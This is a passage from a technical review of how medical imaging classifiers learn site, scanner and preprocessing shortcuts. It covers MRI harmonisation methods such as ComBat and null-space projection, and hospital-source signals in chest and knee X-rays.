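Men's brains are larger on average, and affine alignment removed this real sign of sex while making it easier to recognise which study a scan came from. Accuracy fell in every row of the table except the one where study and sex coincided, where it rose.

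The last two rows measure a different harm, which is poor performance on images from another scanner. A classifier trained only on UK Biobank cannot learn to use the study as a shortcut, because all its training scans come from the same study, but it can still learn rules that work poorly on another scanner's images. After affine alignment, this classifier scored 62.16% on Cam-CAN, compared with 77.70% for one trained on Cam-CAN. After rigid alignment the gap was only about three points, presumably because brain size does not depend on the scanner.

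A more direct test of the shortcut would have been to apply the classifier trained on Cam-CAN women and UK Biobank men to Cam-CAN men and UK Biobank women. Glocker and colleagues do not report that test.

### Forty-one sites and a map without brightness

In 2023, Souza and colleagues used a much more varied collection of 1,880 scans from 41 sites in 12 studies, made on scanners from three manufacturers. Of the people scanned, 867 had Parkinson's disease and 1,013 were healthy. After the usual preprocessing, the team trained a three-dimensional convolutional network on 80% of each site's scans. The network identified the site of the remaining scans with 85% accuracy.

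Histogram matching left the accuracy at 85%. In saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences the output, the frontal lobe and some background regions mattered less after histogram matching. The network seems to have compensated with information from elsewhere in the brain, although saliency maps are only a rough guide.

For a harder test, the team removed brightness altogether. Non-linear registration finds, for every point r in the atlas, the matching point φ(r) in a patient's brain. The Jacobian determinant

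J(r) = det ∇φ(r)

is the factor by which a tiny cube of tissue at r grows or shrinks under that mapping. The researchers stored its logarithm at every point, which gives a deformation map called a log-Jacobian map. Where the patient's brain matches the atlas in volume, the value is log 1 = 0. A region twice as large gets about 0.69 and a region half as large gets about −0.69.

When trained on these maps, the network still identified the site correctly 54% of the time. The maps may differ between sites for several reasons. Unevenness in a scanner's magnetic field can distort the shape of the brain in the image, and histogram matching does not correct this. Registration also uses brightness to find matching points, so a difference in contrast can shift the match. The people scanned at different sites may also differ in brain anatomy.

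Similar measures also cause problems for disease classifiers. In *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, Saqib and Horovitz (2024) extracted deformation measures and other measurements of brain structure from scans from 11 scanners. When they trained Parkinson's classifiers on one scanner's data at a time, the AUCs differed so much that they took this as confirmation of scanner effects.

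When Souza and colleagues shuffled their scans into ten artificial sites, accuracy fell to about 10%, so a flaw in the method is unlikely to explain these results. The 41 real sites have a different baseline. Guessing would give 2.4% if they were all the same size, but they were not, and the headline figures are plain accuracy, not balanced accuracy, so the true baseline is above 2.4%. The 85% is far too high for one large site to explain, given that the network recognised many sites. The 54% is harder to interpret, although the network identified 18 sites precisely from the deformation maps.

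The network also identified the site less accurately for people with Parkinson's than for healthy people. From the ordinary scans, it named the right site for 75% of people with Parkinson's and 93% of healthy people. From the deformation maps, it did so for 32% and 74%. In statistical tests, disease status and scanner type contributed significantly to accuracy with all three kinds of image, and age also contributed with the deformation maps. On those maps, the network relied on the fluid-filled ventricles and the folds of the cortex, which change with age but are also difficult to align. Souza and colleagues could not determine which of these explained the network's reliance on them.

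### How much of the signal comes from the people

Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, collected 35,320 scans from 17 studies and reduced each to a list of brain volumes and cortical thicknesses. They then trained a random forest to predict which study a scan came from, using only healthy participants and trimming the two largest studies. It was correct 71.5% of the time, against a chance level of 7.8% after adjusting for study size. For comparison, a classifier given only age and sex was correct 37.9% of the time.

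Age and sex therefore explain a good part of the result but leave a large part unexplained. Studies also recruit people who differ in education or general health, which could explain some of the remainder. But the classifier also distinguished two autism collections, ABIDE I and ABIDE II, whose participants were of similar ages.

Wachinger and colleagues then tried to remove the signal by z-scoring each measurement within each imaging site. With brain volumes alone, accuracy fell from 69% to 43%, but the correlation between age and the size of the ventricles almost disappeared. If one site scans children and another scans older adults, z-scoring by site gives both groups an average of zero, which erases the average difference between their brains. ComBat, set to preserve the effects of age and sex, kept the correlation but left accuracy at 50%.

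The grey-matter result of Glocker and colleagues is easier to interpret than the deformation-map result because their two groups had the same ages and the same proportion of women. Age and sex therefore cannot explain why the study could be identified from the grey-matter maps.

### Does a Parkinson's classifier use the site?

Souza and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not shown a disease classifier using the same cues as their site classifier. In a follow-up on the same 1,880 scans, *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues trained a network that recognised Parkinson's disease with 74% accuracy. They then froze the network and trained linear probes on its features. The probes predicted the site with 71% accuracy and the scanner model, out of 19, with 79% accuracy.

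The Parkinson's network had never received a site label, yet a simple probe recovered the site from its features almost as often as the dedicated site classifier had (85%). *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that site signal can appear even in the features of untrained networks, so the probe's result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Souza and colleagues therefore ran a mediation analysis, which splits the association between a patient's true diagnosis and the network's prediction into a part that runs through the probe's guess of the site or scanner and a part that does not. For the site, the two parts were about equal, at 1.50 and 1.49. For the scanner, the part that ran through the guess was smaller, at 0.73 compared with 2.00. Both results were statistically significant, and they concluded that the site and the scanner may contribute significantly to the predicted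 diagnosis.

The probe predicts the site from the same features that the network uses for diagnosis. One of the data sources, OASIS, supplied only healthy people. Even if a network had learned only genuine signs of Parkinson's, the probe could still predict OASIS from the absence of those signs, and the analysis would then attribute part of the diagnosis to the site. The result is therefore consistent with a shortcut but does not establish one. The same imbalance also ruled out adversarial unlearning as a remedy, because it needs either patients and healthy people from every scanner or a healthy group that covers all the scanners.

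In a later talk, Matthias Wilms, one of the senior researchers, described testing the model on a site held out of training. According to *Parkinson’s Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, an account of the talk by MIDAS at the University of Michigan, clinicians had already approved of the model because its saliency maps highlighted regions known to matter in Parkinson's. Its accuracy suddenly dropped at the held-out site. The account does not include the size of the drop, and the site may have differed from the others in its patients as well as its scanner.

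### Augmentation, and an accidental test with borrowed scans

Neither Glocker and colleagues nor Souza and colleagues tested augmentation. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) preprocessed scans with skull removal, bias-field correction, non-linear registration and WhiteStripe normalisation, and during training they randomly rotated and flipped the scans and added noise. Their networks still identified the scanner's manufacturer (GE, Philips or Siemens) with more than 98% accuracy in three collections and 93% to 96% in a fourth. One of those three collections, the Alzheimer's collection ADNI1, had similar numbers of scans from each manufacturer, so always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been only about 35% accurate.

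This shows that a network trained to identify the manufacturer can still do so despite these augmentations. Kushol and colleagues did not compare training with and without augmentation, so their results do not show how much it reduces a disease classifier's use of manufacturer differences.

The researchers trained separate Parkinson's classifiers for each scanner manufacturer, using scans from the PPMI study. PPMI had too few healthy people, so they borrowed scans of healthy people from ADNI2, another Alzheimer's collection. The GE group had 123 scans of patients and only 34 of healthy people, so balancing it fully would have required about 89 borrowed scans. Philips would have needed about 74 and Siemens about 17.

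The best network's accuracy followed the same order, with 88% for GE, 82% for Philips and 72% for Siemens, as did the accuracy of the three other networks in the main comparison. Kushol and colleagues suggest that the borrowed scans may explain the difference. The healthy people in ADNI2 were about 75 years old on average and the Parkinson's patients about 62, so a network could separate many patients from healthy people by recognising age or the source study, without learning anything about Parkinson's. Three manufacturers are too few to prove this, but a shortcut would produce this kind of pattern, which appeared after the full preprocessing pipeline and with augmentation.

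When the researchers trained the same type of network on one manufacturer's scans and tested it on the other two, its accuracy for Parkinson's was only 60% to 67%. The results for Alzheimer's disease varied. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for a network trained on Philips scans from ADNI2, but stayed at 86% for one trained on GE scans from ADNI1. Applying ComBat to every point in the images seldom helped.

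### Stronger harmonisation

Histogram matching is a simple form of harmonisation. Souza and colleagues thought generative networks, which redraw a scan in the style of another site, might do better. Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, tested several such networks on the 1,112 scans of ABIDE I. They converted scans from 16 sites to resemble those of a seventeenth, New York University, and evaluated one slice per person. They report all results as balanced accuracy, where guessing would score about 6%.

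The outcome depended on which slices the researchers used to train the site classifier. A classifier trained on the original slices identified the site of other original slices with 92% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 33% to 45% after histogram matching or conversion by two kinds of generative network, CycleGAN and a diffusion model. New classifiers trained on the converted slices were 87% to 91% accurate, so the drop, which many studies would count as success, did not show that the site information was gone. HACA3, a published harmonisation network used with its original weights, worked better. Accuracy on its output was 25% to 29% for a classifier trained on the originals and 75% for one trained on the output itself.

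A site classifier trained on the original images may fail on harmonised ones simply because they differ from its training images. To demonstrate this, Islam and colleagues blurred the original slices. The blur made the brightness values less like New York's, yet it cut one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 7%. Developers usually train disease models on the harmonised images, so the relevant figure is the accuracy of a site classifier trained on those same images.

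Some of the remaining signal did not come from brightness. The outline of the head alone identified the site with 73% to 86% accuracy, compared with 22% for age, sex and diagnosis together. The researchers repeated the comparison after removing the skull and scalp, which eliminates that outline. With HACA3, a classifier given the brain images did no better than one given only the brain's shape, which suggests that HACA3 had removed much of the site information the first classifier could use. But a classifier given only the histogram of brightness values still identified the site with 48% accuracy.

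The test set had only 2 to 15 people per site, and the researchers used their own untuned versions of every method except HACA3. A carefully tuned method might remove more site information. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* (2026) compared methods across 58 sites, and the one it presents gave the lowest site accuracy while preserving information about age. A diffusion model in the same comparison also lowered balanced site accuracy, to 16.6%, but age predictions from its images had larger errors. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) warns that low site accuracy can mean a method has removed biological information along with scanner effects.

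The new method avoided that problem better than the diffusion model did, but the test for site differences used logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between sites. The experiments on ABIDE I used deep networks, and a deep network trained on the new method's images might detect differences that the logistic regression missed.

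## Site signal in tiny brain images and untrained networks

Souza and colleagues used probes to identify the scanning site from the features of their Parkinson's network. The network may have learned to detect the site, or scans may differ so much between sites that almost any calculation preserves the difference. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, the independent researcher Saman Rahbar tested these explanations on scans from the autism collections ABIDE I (546 people at six sites) and ABIDE II (989 people at 15 sites).

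### Two controls for a probe

Rahbar used SwinUNETR, a network that turns a scan into features in five stages, from 48 features at the first to 768 at the last. Rahbar froze one copy trained on about 41,000 unlabelled brain scans and another trained on CT scans, then trained linear probes to predict site, sex and autism diagnosis.

Guessing is right more often with two sexes than with six sites, so the raw accuracies are not comparable. Rahbar corrected for this with the score

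d = max(0, (b − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K))

where b is the balanced accuracy and K is the number of categories. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. For six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of 96%, compared with 17% for guessing. For sex, a score of 0.33 means about 67%, compared with 50%. Age is a number, so Rahbar reports R², the share of the variation in age that the prediction explains.

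The first control repeats the probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. This copy still applies random filters to the scan, so scans that differ at the input usually differ at the output too. For the second control, which uses no network, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and gave the 1,728 brightness values directly to the classifier.

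| Input to the classifier | Site, ABIDE I | Best of the other targets, ABIDE I | Site, ABIDE II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain MRI, last stage | 0.948 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Network pretrained on CT, last stage | 0.926 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network, last stage | 0.956 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Scan shrunk to 1,728 voxels | 0.95 | 0.33 | not tested |

The ABIDE II column covers six sites from that dataset, none of which contributed to ABIDE I. The results for the shrunken scans come from 331 people and a single train-test split, so small differences between that row and the others mean little.

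Across all five stages on ABIDE I, site scored between 0.68 and 0.96, and no clinical or demographic target scored above 0.41. Site scores were also high across different untrained networks. Rahbar built three random versions of each of three architectures, and their average site scores at the last stage ranged from 0.92 to 0.99.

Pretraining therefore did not create the site signal in these two networks, and cleaner pretraining data would not have removed it. But both networks have the same architecture, and a different model or training method might add site information.

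On ABIDE I, age was easiest to predict from the middle stage, with an R² of 0.36 to 0.43. At the last stage, which developers most often reuse, R² was only 0.02 to 0.13, while site scores were near their peak.

### Whether the untrained control can favour pretraining

The untrained control would be a poor test of pretraining if pretrained networks could never outperform it. Rahbar compared pretrained and untrained networks on age, sex and diagnosis at every stage, for a total of 30 comparisons. The pretrained network scored higher by at least 0.05 in one comparison, and the untrained network did so in nine. With a single split of the data instead of 50, pretraining appeared to win five. All the networks predicted these targets weakly, so Rahbar acknowledges that the comparison might miss a real benefit of pretraining.

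In other fields, pretrained networks sometimes clearly outperform untrained ones. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. One model detected seizures with an AUC of 0.793 when pretrained and 0.691 with random weights. But a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish a Korean dataset from a Western one (AUC 1.000) using features from any of the five pretrained models. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that untrained networks matched pretrained ones at grouping related genes from cell images, but did much worse at predicting gene activity from kidney tumour tissue.

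One random network is not enough for a precise comparison. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

### What 1,728 voxels can still show

Each voxel of the shrunken scan is about 14 mm wide, several times the thickness of the cortex. An image this coarse cannot show fine texture, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels that identified the hospital in the earlier noise example. If the software made each new voxel by averaging 512 original ones, it also reduced independent noise by a factor of about 23. Coarse features therefore also carry site signal, and augmentation that only blurs images or adds noise would leave that signal largely intact.

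The coarse signal could come from the head's position in the frame, the amount of neck in the scan, the bias field or the overall contrast between tissues. Rahbar did not test these separately.

Standard preprocessing targets several of these differences, but Rahbar applied very little of it. Rahbar turned the scans to a common orientation, resampled them to 1.7 mm voxels, scaled their values to run from 0 to 1, and cropped or padded them to the same size, but did not remove the skull, correct the bias field or align the brains to a template. The score of 0.95 therefore does not show how much coarse signal would remain after a full pipeline, although the earlier experiments with full preprocessing show that plenty of site signal of some kind does.

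When Rahbar repeated the main analysis with 4.6 times as many voxels, the highest score for age, sex or diagnosis rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, so low resolution did not explain the low scores for these clinical targets.

### Scanners or people

The ABIDE sites recruited very different people. Across 17 ABIDE I sites listed in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the average age ranges from 10 to 34, and four sites have no female participants.

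When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, the site score in the deeper stages kept at least 95% of its value. In the shrunken scans, a classifier also could not have identified the site mainly through sex or age, because the scans predicted sex at only 0.33 and age at an R² of 0.07.

The adjustment covers only what the sites recorded, and people at one site may have differed in other ways, such as moving more in the scanner. Scanning the same people at several sites would separate the effects of equipment from differences between the people scanned, but ABIDE has no such scans. Rahbar cites Yamashita and colleagues, who did this and found that differences in equipment and in recruitment were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

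Knowing the site would help little with diagnosing autism in ABIDE I, because the proportion of autistic participants did not differ significantly across the 17 sites. Tao and colleagues tested what happens when the proportion does differ, using BrainLM, a model pretrained on functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. A classifier trained on BrainLM's features diagnosed autism with 58% accuracy when two sites each supplied both patients and healthy people, and with 100% accuracy when one site supplied all the patients and the other all the healthy people.

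### How ComBat removes site differences

If the site signal is already in the scan, developers have to remove it deliberately. ComBat, which *Site effects how-to and when* traces to the analysis of gene activity, adjusts a table of measurements or network features. For each feature of each person, it assumes that

y = α + xβ + γ + δe

Here α is the feature's overall average, x is the set of known facts about the person, such as age, and β gives the effects of those facts on the feature. The site adds a shift γ and multiplies the remaining individual variation e by a scale δ.

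ComBat first estimates α and β from everyone's data. It then standardises the features, as *Characterization of the effects of outliers on ComBat harmonization* explains, so that large differences between them do not distort the next step. That step estimates γ and δ for each site and feature. A site with few people gives unreliable estimates, so ComBat pulls each one towards the site's typical value across all features. Finally, it removes the site's shift and scale and restores the rest:

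y′ = (y − α − xβ − γ) / δ + α + xβ

Suppose a feature averages 10, the known facts have no effect, and a site adds 2 and multiplies the variation by 1.5. ComBat changes a value of 15 to (15 − 10 − 2) / 1.5 + 10 = 12.

In Rahbar's experiment, ComBat reduced the site score at the last stage from 0.94 to 0.000, but that score applies only to linear classifiers. Tao and colleagues found that after ComBat, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from BrainLM's features fell from 84% to 17%, about what it would get by always naming the largest site. A nonlinear classifier's accuracy rose from 61% to 67%.

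ComBat also has trouble when site and diagnosis are linked. If developers leave the diagnosis out of the covariates x, ComBat removes part of the difference between sick and healthy people along with the site differences. If they include it, they need each new patient's diagnosis before they can adjust that patient's data.

In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) predicted age from brain scans at four sites whose participants did not overlap in age. The average error was 6.2 years without harmonisation, 4.3 years when ComBat harmonised the data using the test participants' true ages, and 15.9 years when ComBat was run without age. When the sites' age ranges overlapped fully, the error was about 6 years in all three cases.

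### How iterative null-space projection works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative null-space projection to remove information about gender from the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. To apply it to scans, a researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the site. For two sites, the classifier multiplies the features x by weights w and adds the results, giving w·x. The researcher then subtracts the part of x that lies along w:

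x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

If x is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w·x is 4 and w·w is 2, so x′ is (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The classifier's output is now 1 − 1 = 0, as it is for every other projected scan. With six sites, the classifier has six sets of weights, and the projection removes all their directions.

Other directions may still reveal the site, so the researcher trains a new classifier on the projected features, removes its directions too, and repeats. Rahbar used up to 12 rounds, and the site score at the last stage fell from 0.94 to 0.066, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 22%.

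This method also protects only against linear classifiers. After 35 rounds on word data, the accuracy of Ravfogel and colleagues' linear classifier at recognising gender fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Using many rounds can also disturb the remaining information unnecessarily. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection protected word data about as well as 35 rounds and did less damage.

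### What removal costs

Removing the site directions did not measurably reduce accuracy when Rahbar predicted a single label for people at held-out sites. Balanced accuracy for sex was 58.0% with no removal, 62.6% after projection and 61.6% after ComBat, and neither gain was significant. This is weak evidence that removal is safe, because the features contained little clinical information to lose.

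ComBat did better than projection for autism diagnosis, which Rahbar attributes to ComBat including the diagnosis among its known variables. If ComBat used the test patients' true diagnoses to adjust their features, some of that advantage came from leaked diagnoses and would disappear in a clinic.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing a cue strongly linked to a disease unavoidably worsens the performance of linear classifiers, and illustrates this with 19,237 chest X-rays. Of the images with a chest drain, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. If a score for collapsed lung averages 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, it averages 0.88 in images with a drain and 0.11 in those without.

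Complete linear removal of the drain makes those two averages equal. If it lowers every score in the drain group by 0.77, sick patients with a drain average 0.23, only slightly above the average of 0 for healthy patients without one. Sick patients without a drain still average 1, so the score now separates sick patients with a drain from those without. In the experiment, classifiers could also still detect drains among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by removing only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis.

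Removing the site directions reduced performance much more when Rahbar used the features to outline parts of the brain. This task needs a decoder, a second network that turns features back into a map. Rahbar trained one on scans from two sites and measured its Dice score, the overlap with reference outlines, at other sites. Removing the site directions from the last stage alone changed almost nothing, probably because the decoder also receives features from the earlier stages. Removing them from all five stages cut the score from 0.84 to 0.18. The score for the cortex fell from 0.83 to 0.65, while the score for the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fell from 0.83 to 0.004.

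Removing the same number of random directions left the overall score at 0.83. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy. This is plausible, but Rahbar trained the decoder before removing any directions, so it then received features unlike those it had learned from. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the final layer after projection for this reason, and retraining the decoder might recover some of the loss. Removing random directions only partly controls for this problem, because it may have changed the features much less.

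The decoder scored 0.84 at sites it had never seen, even before any of the strong site signal in its features was removed. This score may be somewhat inflated because the reference outlines came from SynthSeg, software designed to cope with scanner differences.

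## Chest and knee X-rays that reveal their source

Developers usually preprocess X-rays far less than brain scans. The early evidence of hospital shortcuts in chest X-rays comes from models trained on images with hardly any preprocessing. Later studies added cropping, normalisation and augmentation.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19

In 2018, Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels and reported no intensity normalisation or augmentation. A site classifier identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

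Part of the signal came from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the source without them. It divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. This figure probably overstates how widely the signal spreads, because in such a deep network each region's features also draw on the surrounding parts of the image.

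The network also distinguished between two departments of the same hospital, sorting 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency images without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Preprocessing could easily have corrected the reversal, but the researchers noticed it only when they looked through the images by hand.

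Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model uses the hospital as a cue by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large sources. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
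| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on new images from the same two hospitals. In the first row, using the hospital's name alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. None of the gain carried over to Indiana, so the models did not get better at recognising pneumonia. It is less certain whether they got worse there, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval for the balanced model runs from 0.645 to 0.819.

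A model trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH data, with their natural pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Models trained on only one of the two hospitals did worse in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.725. The pooled model may therefore have been the best choice for a new hospital, but the danger was that its developers would have expected an AUC of 0.931 there.

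This imbalance was extreme in early COVID-19 datasets, where all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and a large set of negative ones from the NIH. They kept only upright frontal views and described no augmentation. Their networks did well on images held back from training but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did the original networks when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

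DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond to such cues but not how often the cues decided a diagnosis.

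Collecting both classes from one region did not solve the problem. The researchers also trained networks on Spanish images, with negative cases from one Valencia hospital and positive cases from several hospitals in the same regional system. These networks did well on new images from the same collections and poorly on the American and web-sourced ones.

### Naming the dataset after cropping and z-scoring

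Cropping would have removed many of the markers that influenced these models, and normalisation might have removed other differences. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested how much information about the site remains after such steps. They took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public collections: NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC from the United States, and PadChest from Spain. They saved all the images in the same file format with the same compression, resized them to the same dimensions and z-scored each one. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

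The researchers trained three networks to identify which collection an X-ray came from: AlexNet (an early convolutional network), the newer ResNet50, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The results are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications of a collection. Guessing would score about 25.

| What the network received | AlexNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
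|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the lungs, top corners blacked out | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Lungs, heart and aorta only | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Map of 14 anatomical structures | 85.5 | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Outlines of those structures | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

Markers in the corners cannot explain the first row, and nothing outside the lungs and the central chest can explain the second. To study the remaining signal, Dack and Dai cut the cropped images into patches and shuffled them. ResNet50 still scored 97.8, so it could identify the collection without the layout of the chest. When they shuffled the pixels instead, the score fell to 62.5. If each image had its own random order, only the histogram was left, and the model could still identify the collection from it far more often than chance. Z-scoring had matched the mean and spread of every image's pixel values, but not the shape of their distribution.

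The networks can do without shape when they have texture, but shape also carries a strong signal. ResNet50 scored 88.6 on thin white outlines that contain no brightness or texture. Dack and Dai's conclusion that brightness and texture drive the result fits their evidence, but they go too far in calling anatomical structure largely irrelevant.

The lung outlines probably reveal their source partly because hospitals frame X-rays differently. Each lung fills over 16% of the average PadChest image, compared with 12% to 14% in the other three collections. The software that drew the outlines may also have placed them slightly differently depending on an image's contrast, as can happen with grey-matter maps of the brain.

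Preparing the images may also have left traces. The PadChest images were originally smaller than the others, so resizing affected them differently. The CheXpert and MIMIC images were already JPEGs, a format that discards some fine detail, while the researchers converted the NIH and PadChest images from PNG, which keeps all of it. Such fine traces are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ResNet50 still scored 93.7 on images only 32 pixels wide. Similarly, a linear classifier could identify the site from brain scans shrunk to 1,728 voxels.

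Augmentation made little difference. Dack and Dai applied 13 random changes to brightness and texture during training, and the score on the cropped images fell from 99.3 to 98.3, whether each change had a 20% or a 50% chance of occurring. With MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, the score was 97.6, and with all the augmentations combined it was 96.0. Stronger changes might have lowered the score further.

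The patients also differ between collections. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most PadChest patients are over 65, while patients between 40 and 65 dominate CheXpert and the NIH collection, and CheXpert has a clear majority of men. A network can detect age and sex in a chest X-ray, so these differences help it identify the source. They cannot account for a score of 99 on their own, because all the collections include men and women of overlapping ages.

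None of this shows that a disease model trained on the four collections would use the signal. Dack and Dai did not train one.

### When the processing is the cue

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a disease model, using a preprocessing step as the cue. They used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. They applied histogram equalisation to every image and augmented the training images with random crops and rotations of up to 15 degrees. They also blurred each image to reduce noise, using one of two Gaussian filters that differed only in strength.

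A network could identify which of two filters had been applied to an image, with an AUC of 0.73, 0.85 or 0.98 depending on the pair of filters. The paper lists the filter widths as numbers between 0.1 and 0.5 without a unit, so it is hard to judge how visible the differences were. If the unit were pixels, the two filters in the pair with an AUC of 0.85 would leave an image practically unchanged, so the numbers probably refer to some other scale.

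The researchers then trained networks to diagnose heart failure. In one version of the training data, the filter was unrelated to the diagnosis. In the other, all images from patients with heart failure had one filter and all other images had a second. In the test images, filter and diagnosis were unrelated. The network trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.82. Training on the other version reduced the AUC to 0.62 with the pair of filters that was hardest to tell apart, and to 0.51 and 0.53, close to guessing, with the other two pairs.

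This experiment isolates the shortcut unusually well because both versions used the same X-rays of the same patients, so neither anatomy nor patient mix can explain the difference. Histogram equalisation, cropping and rotation did not prevent the failure, as expected, because none of them reverses a blur.

Jabbour and colleagues recovered part of the loss by changing the training. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia on images where the filter was unrelated to the diagnosis, then froze all but the last layer, which they retrained for heart failure. With the pair of filters that was easiest to tell apart, the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.69.

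Real datasets can contain shortcuts similar to, but less extreme than, a perfect match between filter and diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, that property is available as a shortcut. Both sharpness and contrast separated the classes in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists. Neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals, two of which drew on several institutions. Careful collection can therefore prevent these two shortcuts, but the test covers only properties for which someone has built a network.

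### Beer, beans and knees

The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee arthritis, X-rayed people at several clinical centres. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to identify the centre from a knee X-ray, which it did with more than 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed between centres, so a model meant to predict knee outcomes could gain accuracy by recognising the centre.

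Three of the same researchers, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), then trained ResNet18 to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. A knee X-ray should reveal neither. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, which is too low to be useful but clearly better than chance in a dataset of more than 25,000 X-rays.

ZME Science reports that the networks found such patterns even after extensive preprocessing and normalisation, and could also predict a patient's sex, the clinical site and the manufacturer of the X-ray machine. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers' attempts to correct for such variables helped only slightly. When they kept a network from learning one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored.

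Ordinary training makes this kind of substitution likely. Suppose the centre, the machine and the patient's sex all predict beer drinking. Once the network has learned the strongest of these cues, learning the others may barely reduce the error, so it may not learn them. If the researchers remove the strongest cue, learning the next one reduces the error more, and the network becomes more likely to learn it. Koback and colleagues attributed this kind of bias to insufficient preprocessing. Later that year, Hill and colleagues concluded that preprocessing cannot simply remove or adjust the features involved.

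Fairly weak correlations are enough to produce such results. If 63% of patients avoided beans at one centre and 37% at another of equal size, a model that recognised only the centre would have an AUC of 0.63. For beer, rates of 73% and 27% would give 0.73. Several cues together could produce the same AUCs with smaller differences in each.

Some of those cues could be real anatomy, even though Dartmouth Health describes the diet predictions as having no medical basis. What people eat and drink varies with sex, age, background and body weight, and an X-ray shows some of these. Men's knees are larger on average, and a heavier person has more soft tissue around the joint. Excess weight also contributes to arthritis. A model could therefore predict beer drinking to some extent from the patient's body, without using cues about the hospital.

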